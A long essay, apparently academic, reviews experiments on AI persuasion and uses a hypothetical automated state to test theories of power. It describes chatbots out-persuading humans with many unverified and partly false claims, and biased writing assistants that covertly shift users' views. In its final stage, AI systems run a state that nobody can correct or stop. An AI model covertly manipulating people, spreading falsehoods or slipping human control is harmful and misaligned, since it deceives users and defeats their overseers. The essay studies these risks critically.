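Choices between candidates seem harder to change. Scientific American reports that when more than 2,000 American adults talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, their preferences shifted by a couple of points on a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in the British experiments, a conversation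 with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The British sample was far larger, so its result is probably more reliable for British policy issues.

Rulers could always hire human propagandists, so it also matters whether AI is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Crowd workers shifted participants' views by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation on issues they had chosen themselves. AI shifted them by about 14 points. Among participants who initially opposed the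 position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different human groups.

The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect only to 9.7 points, and the improvement may have been due to chance. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and about 12 under these limits.

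Across the different groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the 2025 experiments, instructions to use facts lowered the share of claims rated accurate from 78 to 62 per cent for one version of GPT-4o. But telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason people changed their minds.

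This matters for Habermas's test because a listener who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't examine many of them. Nobody need have intended this obstacle, and participants apparently didn't feel hindered by it, since they said they had learned a lot. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 research, Argyle borrows Habermas's phrase "unforced force of the better argument" and says that this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A single conversation with a one-sided chatbot offers information about only one position, and some of that information is unreliable.

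### How long the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British experiments still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that also covers the American experiment, reports that about a third of the effect there remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the experiments with debaters and canvassers rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

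These results slightly weaken Habermas's claim that no regime can enlarge the sources of its power at will, because a chatbot can produce new convictions on demand, at least in people who agree to talk to it. But the convictions mostly disappear within a year. The president could have his assistant repeat the conversation every week, though nobody yet knows whether the effects would accumulate. His support would then need constant renewal by a machine, whereas power in Arendt's sense is constantly renewed by people acting together.

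The experiments may understate what the ruler could achieve. After the study, participants went back to a country with competing newspapers, parties and chatbots, which probably helped the effect fade, whereas his citizens would go back to the same assistant. But the experiments may also overstate his influence, because researchers paid participants to take part, and outside a study people who aren't interested in politics can close the chat. Science Media Centre Spain also quotes an expert who notes that participants in the American experiment had volunteered and knew it was an experiment.

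One also can't predict the effect on a country by multiplying an average effect by the number of citizens. People talk to their families and colleagues, who may reinforce a new opinion or ridicule it. Rival parties would use AI too, and their efforts might cancel out. If so, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the study with the debaters, much would depend on the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions it argues for.

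### Whether people act on it

Opinions are of limited use to a ruler if nobody acts on them. In the last of the experiments with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. When participants got another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

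Signing a petition is closer to politics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

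Facts changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act produced more. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. If this holds for politics generally, AI may help a president more by getting his existing supporters to act than by finding him new ones. Arendt's test would then raise no new problem, because the supporters would have formed their opinions before talking to the AI.

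But people who sign a petition alone at a computer are hardly acting in concert, since none of them has to rely on the others. No participant in these experiments had to turn up somewhere, trust a stranger or stay when it became dangerous, as the volunteers at the ministries would have to. The experiments therefore measure something a ruler might use to get people to act together, not power in Arendt's sense.

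### Writing assistants

Writing assistants, which suggest how to finish a sentence, can influence people less conspicuously than a chatbot that openly argues for a position. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

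Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), tested the same idea in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons among the subjects. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

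*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: people often start responding to an assistant's idea before they have worked out their own. The research on writing assistants measured attitudes soon after the task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. But someone who writes with the same assistant every day is exposed to its influence each time, even without having a political conversation.

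Writing assistants could also distort the debate that Arendt's test requires. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how readers misjudge people who have used AI to write. If an assistant makes a hesitant letter about the postponed election confident and polished, the neighbours who read it will respond to an opinion that its author doesn't quite hold. They may all talk to one another and still misjudge how much they differ.

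### When AI helps people find common ground

People can also use AI to reach agreement without anyone choosing the answer in advance. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a system for this, the "Habermas Machine". Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the best draft, and the system revises it. In tests with 5,734 people in Britain, more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and members' views often moved closer together. The statements took account of dissenters as well as the majority.

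Despite its name, it's doubtful that the system would pass Habermas's test. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberating. Free discussion may lead to agreement, but on Volpe's reading Habermas did not want anyone to organise the discussion to produce it. The system also doesn't inform anybody. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it looks for common ground among people assumed to be informed already. If the tenants in the farming district used it, they would probably get a fair and well-written statement praising their landlords, because none of them would have mentioned the rents.

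The machine produces a kind of agreement close to Arendt's, though she might object that the members write to it and not to one another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up, defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing it. The outcome can even be a statement of what the group still disagrees about. Such an agreement resembles the settlers' compacts, but the participants in an experiment go home once the statement is finished, whereas the settlers then had to build a colony together.

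A more modest use of AI leaves the talking to people. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one participant in an online conversation about a divisive policy an assistant that suggested ways to phrase a message, which the participant could accept, change or ignore. The other participant then rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. This is perhaps the best result in this research by Arendt's test, because the AI helped people to go on disagreeing with each other.

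*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back, so it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. These representatives might find a compromise that the participants would never have had time to look for. But until the participants have read and adopted it, they haven't formed an opinion or promised anyone anything, so the compromise would give a government no power in Arendt's sense.

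### Which test separates persuasion from manipulation?

Arendt's test hardly distinguishes between the persuasion experiments. Each participant had one partner and no opportunity to debate with other participants, so an honest canvasser fails the test just as a chatbot that got a third of its facts wrong does. Applying the test properly would require knowing whether participants later discussed their new opinion with people who disagreed, and whether they joined anyone in acting on it.

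The experiments help in applying Lukes's test because a randomly chosen control group shows what people would otherwise have thought, far more convincingly than a comparison of two steel towns does. But the control group's opinions come from parents, newspapers and perhaps other chatbots, so they needn't be autonomous either. The experiments also don't establish whose interests the new opinions serve. A woman may move ten points up the scale because she has learned something true about a policy that would benefit her, or because a chatbot has misled her into supporting one that would ruin her.

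Habermas's test works best for these experiments because it concerns the exchange itself, which the researchers recorded. They know whether the claims were accurate and, in some experiments, whether participants noticed the influence. By this standard, the biased writing assistant is the clearest case of manipulation. A chatbot that is open about its aim and gives accurate evidence would be persuading people rather than manipulating them. Most of the conversations fall between these two cases, since participants could probably tell which side their partner was on but not which claims were false. The same applies to conversations with the human debaters, who were arguing for cash prizes.

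The test also requires removing the block to see which opinions survive, and there is little evidence on this. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are less easily persuaded by an AI they believe to be politically biased. Williams-Ceci's warnings made no difference, but this doesn't show that the participants' opinions were sound, because a warning that suggestions are slanted doesn't tell people what the assistant left out. A better experiment would show participants which claims were false and what an opponent would have answered, let them argue about it with one another, and ask for their opinion again some weeks later.

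In the president's country, even that might not be enough, because people would prepare for the argument with the same assistant. A researcher might learn more from citizens who had moved abroad and started using a different assistant.

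## One automated state judged by each concept of power

Arendt, Habermas, Lukes and the realists each prefer examples that suit their own concept. Arendt writes about unarmed crowds and tanks, Lukes about a steel town where few people complained, and the realists about garrisons and ships. Their verdicts are easier to compare if they all judge the same case.

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the government wants to clear 3,000 households from a harbour district and build a power station there. The country passes through four stages, and the government gives the same order in each.

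1. *Staffed by people.* About 400,000 people work in the army, the police and the government's offices, and taxes on wages pay for them. Clerks have to send the eviction notices, judges have to approve them, and 2,000 police officers have to turn up on the day. The government won a fair election, and anyone may criticise the plan.
2. *Staffed by AI.* AI does most of that work, and only 20,000 staff remain. Machines serve the notices and clear the streets. But most people outside the government still have ordinary jobs, and nearly all its money comes from taxes on their wages.
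3. *Ruled by seven.* Seven people command the automated forces and own an automated economy that pays for them. An order takes effect if four of the seven approve it. Elections have stopped.
4. *Undirected.* The seven keep their titles but can no longer follow, correct or stop what the systems do. The systems clear the harbour, and nobody can find out why.

| Stage | Arendt | Habermas | Lukes | Realists |
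|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed by people | The government has the power its supporters give it. | Citizens create power in debate, and officials use it. | The government has power over the residents, and its staff have some over the government. | Those who run the state's organisation have power. |
| Staffed by AI | The government keeps its power as long as people support it. Perhaps none has dissolved. | Administrative power grows. Citizens' power still counts if parliament makes the law. | The government gains power over everyone. Police and clerks lose theirs, but taxpayers keep some. | The government needs to bargain only with taxpayers. Power has moved, not dissolved. |
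| Ruled by seven | The seven have a little, if they need one another. The rest of the state's power has dissolved. | The seven have administrative power. Citizens' power no longer reaches the state. | The seven have nearly all the power over others. | Power is more concentrated than ever. |
| Undirected | Nobody in the state has power. | Administration runs without anyone's law to direct it. | Nobody has power, unless the systems count as agents. | The systems have power if they have something like a will. Otherwise nobody does. |

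### Automating the staff

The verdicts on the first stage differ little, except about the police officers and clerks who could obstruct the order. Lukes would say they have power over the government whether or not they use it, while Arendt would say they have power only if they act together. She describes a National Guardsman who threw down his weapon during the unrest at Berkeley in 1969 and said he couldn't stand it any more. He was given a psychiatric examination and diagnosed with "suppressed aggressions". The authorities could treat one man's refusal as an illness, but they could hardly have done so if a whole regiment had refused.

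At the second stage, the government may keep its power in Arendt's sense even though it has lost its 380,000 staff. She measures a government's power by its support, and dismissed clerks may go on supporting it. If most people still support the government, it has about as much power as before, although it now needs that power less.

The taxpayers are a more awkward case for Arendt, because a ruler can depend on millions of people who give him no support. A nurse whose employer deducts tax from her wages helps to pay for the harbour clearance even if she hates it. The state depends on her work, but she isn't acting in concert with anyone, so she adds nothing to the government's power in Arendt's sense. She can use that dependence only by getting many others to stop working too, and all of them would lose their wages while they did.

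Habermas would probably have only a limited objection to the second stage. In his theory, officials don't have to share the citizens' convictions, and neither would the machines that replace them. If parliament passed the eviction law after an open debate, machines that apply it faithfully carry out the citizens' decision at least as well as clerks did. He would worry about cases where the law is vague, because the machines' designers then decide what it means, and the courts may be unable to find out how they decided.

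A more detailed account of power over people helps with the other two verdicts. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems that help determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. He says one agent can have power over another by making the other's life go better or worse, changing their options, or changing their beliefs and desires. Such power can grow in degree (how strongly it affects a person), scope (how much of the person's life it covers) and concentration (how many people one agent has it over).

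Automation can raise all three without any change in the law. Suppose the government fines harbour residents $500 for every week they stay, but clerks used to collect only one fine in five. A resident would have paid $100 a week on average. Once software takes the money straight from her bank account, she pays the full $500. Lazar's example is a leased car that stops working when the driver misses a payment. If the same software also controls the residents' travel passes and school places, the government has power over more of their lives, and a single official can change the settings for everyone at once.

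For Lukes, the government's gain in power is largely the police officers' loss, since the officers could once stop the eviction and now they can't. The realists would add that the government no longer has to bargain with its own staff, so in Mann's terms its despotic power has grown along with its infrastructural power. But the government still has to bargain with people whose wages it taxes, at least if they manage to organise.

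### Seven people who need nobody

The concepts disagree most at the third stage, where the seven have nearly all the power in the country by Lukes's definition and hardly any by Arendt's. They have a little power in Arendt's sense because they act in concert, like a junta whose members must agree before using their machines, but nobody else supports them. If four of them approve the order only out of fear of the others, the seven may not have even that much.

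Arendt did not think that dominating others required much power. She wrote that a foreign conqueror can easily dominate a nation that has an impotent government and isn't used to exercising political power. The harbour residents may be in that position after twenty years of machines running everything. If they still meet and act together, they have power of their own, but it won't save their homes.

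The realist Menge would probably think that Arendt underestimates the power of the seven. The machines might let seven people do together what used to take 400,000, much as ships extended the reach of the Portuguese. The machines can increase what the group can do without joining it. This suggests that Arendt should not have made a government's power proportional to the number of its supporters, at least when groups' equipment differs so much.

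On Habermas's view, the seven have the administrative part of political power without the communicative part. They can still enforce decisions, but those decisions don't come from debate among citizens. On the narrow version of his theory, the citizens' communicative power ended when the elections did. On the wider version, which Flynn prefers, the residents still generate it in their meeting halls, but no law turns it into administrative power.

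Would the seven have any reason to treat the residents fairly? The most useful discussion of this question is in *Artificial Persons*, where Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system without feelings could be a person with political claims. They use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. People share a territory, face moderate scarcity, are open to attack, and have roughly equal abilities, so nobody can dominate the rest. Under these conditions, fair terms are in everyone's interest.

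Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that artificial persons might be able to cooperate on fair terms even if they had no need to cooperate. Such beings could copy themselves easily, last indefinitely and live on electricity. Aristotle remarked that a god has no need to live in a city, and they ask whether the same might be true of artificial persons.

The argument applies equally well to the seven. They are ordinary people, but their equipment means they are no longer roughly equal to everyone else and are hardly vulnerable. They still compete with the other ten million for scarce land and electricity, but this doesn't mean they need those people, and it may give them a reason to clear more districts.

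This removes a selfish motive for the seven to be fair, but they may still owe the residents something. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a being with a person's capacities has valid claims even when those claims complicate everyone else's lives. If that is true of a machine, it is surely true of the people in the harbour. Whether rulers need cooperation therefore affects how they are likely to behave much more than how they ought to behave.

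### When nobody gives the orders

Arendt would recognise the fourth stage as a literal case of "rule by Nobody". She wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put under pressure. She also quoted a 1960s warning that the advice elites take from computers might "pursue completely abstract problems" instead of human objectives. She suggested that power involves a "we-will" as well as a "we-can". At this stage the state can clear the harbour, but no group of people wants to clear it.

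This is probably no longer violence in Arendt's sense, because nobody is using the machines to achieve an end. The residents face something closer to what she called force, like a flood. So the claim that only violence remains fits the seven, or one of them acting alone, better than it fits a state that nobody directs.

Arendt's remarks also support conflicting predictions about how the residents would react. She thought bureaucracy makes violence more attractive, but also that nobody feels rage at an earthquake. Presumably the residents would riot if they believed someone could still switch the systems off, and would otherwise adapt.

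Lazar argues that the systems themselves could have power. An agent very likely has power over someone, on his account, if it can substantially affect that person, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails this test, because the people who installed it control it. The systems at the fourth stage probably pass. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT already exercise power over their users, but this is less convincing, because the companies that run them can retrain or withdraw them.

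Lukes's test is stricter, because it also requires that the system could have found out what effects it was having. A capable system might pass, but Lukes would probably look first for people who could have foreseen the result, such as the seven when they gave up control, or the engineers who built systems nobody could stop. Those people exercised power at that time, even if they have none now.

Realists disagree about what power is. Weber's definition requires an actor with a will, so a realist who follows him has to decide whether the automated systems have anything like a will. A realist who, like Waltz, measures power by capabilities would find as much power as before and might not ask whose it is. A neighbouring state deciding whether to invade may not need to know whose it is either.

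### Which step each critic rejects

The substitution argument has five steps, and the critics do not all object to the same one.

- *Power is a group's ability to act in concert.* Lukes came to accept such an ability as one kind of power, but not as the only kind. Habermas accepts it as an account of how power arises, not of how people acquire and use it.
- *A ruler has power only through the people who cooperate with him.* Lukes denies this, since a man can have power over someone he has tied up. Habermas thinks that officials can go on using administrative power after the agreement behind it has lapsed. Mann and Popitz accept that rulers need helpers, but deny that they need most people.
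- *AI can come to do all the work.* None of the critics has a theoretical reason to deny this prediction. Menge's emphasis on maintenance is a reason to expect it to come true later than an enthusiast would think.
- *The machines are implements and do not become members of the group.* Menge weakens this step, because he counts equipment as part of a group's organisation. Lazar weakens it further by allowing that some systems have power of their own.
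- *When the ruler no longer needs people's cooperation, it ends.* Habermas and Lukes both give reasons to doubt this. People may go on supporting the seven out of an illusion, and the persuasion experiments suggest that AI could help to maintain one, at least for a time.

If machines could be persons, they would no longer be mere implements. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in counting as a person anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They doubt that current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them unless someone deliberately builds them in. But systems that did have them could perhaps make and keep promises to one another. The state would then have power in something like Arendt's sense, although no human would share in it.

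Arendt might still refuse to call it power, because she thought action requires people who differ from one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an AI system could split into identical copies and merge them again, so nobody could say how many votes it should have. A thousand copies that never disagree wouldn't be a group in Arendt's sense, because they would be more like one person.

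### Does power concentrate instead of dissolving?

Of the critics, Lukes and most realists would say that power at the third stage has been concentrated rather than dissolved. Some 2,000 police officers could once stop the eviction by staying at home, but now four people can order it and nobody can stop them. As far as the eviction goes, the seven have gained what the officers lost, so we can say that power has been transferred, as long as "power" means power over people.

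The summary fits Habermas's concept of power less well. Administrative power has become concentrated, but the citizens' communicative power has either ended or lost its connection to the state. It hasn't moved to the seven, who have no more reasons on their side than before. In the fourth stage, power isn't concentrated at all unless the systems count as agents, because no person holds it.

Some abilities also don't pass to the seven, even at the third stage. Suppose the residents once met to oppose the eviction, got to know one another and started a night school that none of them had planned. If fear or distrust later keeps them apart, they can no longer run it, but the seven haven't gained the ability to run one with their neighbours. Read's objection to zero-sum accounts of power applies well here.

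The critics all accept that people lose leverage when a state stops needing them, but they disagree with Arendt about how much leverage most people had. Mann would say that a harbour resident who had no organisation beyond her own street could never do much to the government. The police officers and clerks lost a great deal. She may have lost mainly the chance that one of them would take her side, though that could still matter a lot to her on the morning of the eviction.

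Habermas and Lukes would add that people's cooperation doesn't always serve them. The tenants in the farming district supported a council that evicted them, so they would lose little if the state no longer needed that kind of support. Lukes's third dimension of power may even become less important at the third stage, because rulers who don't need anyone's consent have less reason to shape what people believe. The residents might then understand their situation better than before, even as they became less able to change it.

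So the only meaning of "dissolves" that survives every critique is that the subjects lose leverage. The residents may still be able to act together, just as the dockers can still strike even though their strike no longer hurts the port's owner.

### Without the word "power"

Translation causes some of the disagreement. As Bojanic notes, Thomas McCarthy's English version of Habermas's essay translates the German *Gewalt* as "force", where Arendt, writing in English, used "violence". Arendt gave "force" a separate meaning, so an English reader can easily think she and Habermas are discussing different things, or that they agree when they don't.

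We can test how much of the remaining dispute is verbal by having everyone describe the case without the word "power" and seeing what they still disagree about. At the third stage, Arendt and Lukes would agree that the seven can clear the harbour, that the residents can't prevent it, that a strike would achieve nothing and that hardly anyone supports the government. Their opposite verdicts on the seven are therefore mostly a difference in vocabulary. But at least four other disagreements remain.

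One concerns *stability*. Arendt accepted that a regime without power could last. She knew of "utterly impotent regimes" that had survived for long periods because nobody tested them or because they avoided war. Her example of a regime heading for paralysis, the Soviet Union, needed people to run its factories, whereas an automated economy could keep running while its people did nothing. The realists therefore seem to have the better argument here. The seven are probably in more danger from one another and from their own machines than from the public.

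Arendt's one good reply is her claim that monopolising power dries up its sources elsewhere in a country. If district councils decide nothing for thirty years, nobody will learn to run a waterworks with people they dislike. When the automated system fails, the state may have nobody who can do its work. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly communities with different habits of self-government recover from long power cuts.

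The parties would also disagree about *legitimacy*. Lazar argues that it depends on who uses power and how, as well as on what they use it for. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple controlled the phone software that contact-tracing apps needed to work well. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't help officials tracing contacts by hand. Even if the companies weighed privacy and health correctly, Lazar thinks the decision belonged to democratic health authorities. By the same argument, the seven would still lack legitimacy if they rehoused every harbour family in a better flat.

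Arendt thought a government's legitimacy came from how its people first came together, whereas Habermas wanted citizens to keep making the laws. If the voters had properly amended the constitution to put the seven in charge, Habermas would object as soon as citizens stopped doing so. Arendt could object that the voters had given up their power, as people do in the contract with a ruler that she rejected, but her account of legitimacy gives her less to say about whether later generations are bound by that decision.

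On *responsibility*, the disagreement is mainly between Lukes and Lazar. Lazar thinks that a system can exercise power without being a moral agent, so the system at the fourth stage could have a great deal of power with nobody to blame for what it does today. Lukes ties power to responsibility, which encourages people to look for a culprit. That would be sensible soon after the seven lost control, but would achieve much less eighty years later, when everyone who might have prevented the loss was dead.

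The residents' *ability to start something new together* is harder to find in the other theories. Arendt thought that people can begin things because each entered the world as a beginner, and that acting together lets them pursue goals they would never have thought of alone. For example, the residents wouldn't have wanted the night school if they hadn't first met about the eviction, so they had no earlier plan for it that somebody could help or hinder.

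### What domination leaves out

Someone might reply that the concept of domination already covers everything wrong with the third stage. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, draws on the Roman contrast between a slave and a free person. The slave is unfree because he depends on a master's will, however much latitude the master gives him. By the same reasoning, the residents are unfree even if the seven never interfere with them, whereas they would count as free under a theory that defined unfreedom only as interference.

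But the third stage could take two forms. In one, the seven leave people alone, and the residents run schools, quarrel in clubs and put on plays. In the other, everyone is equally comfortable, but they live apart, talk mainly to machines and never organise anything. Both populations depend equally on the seven, who could crush either whenever they liked, so by Pettit's test they are equally dominated. Arendt can explain how they differ, because in her sense only the people who still act together have power.

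At the first stage, and perhaps at the second, clubs and schools matter because organised citizens can resist domination, as a defender of that test could point out. At the third stage the clubs can't resist anything, but it still seems much worse to live in the country that has none.

Lazar's account has a similar gap. He mentions "power to" but largely sets it aside, because he thinks a theory of fair distribution can deal with it. That works for abilities that individuals can have separately, such as making a picture with an image generator, since a government could give everyone equal access to one. But a government couldn't divide the harbour residents' ability to run a school together into equal shares, because that ability exists only among them.

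The comparison with slavery may also mislead because the seven have no use for the residents at the third stage. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt wrote that slaves still had a place in a human community because others needed and exploited their labour. She thought stateless people had lost even that, since nobody wanted anything from them. The residents resemble the stateless in this respect, and they can't hope to become indispensable as an exploited worker can.

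This rejoinder is an objection to a theory whose only concept of power is domination, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt Arendt's definition. Allen's term "power with" describes what the clubs have, and Lukes's later account can include it too. The rejoinder also doesn't show that acting together is what people would most mind losing. If the harbour residents had to choose, many would probably give up the night school for a way to stop the bulldozers.
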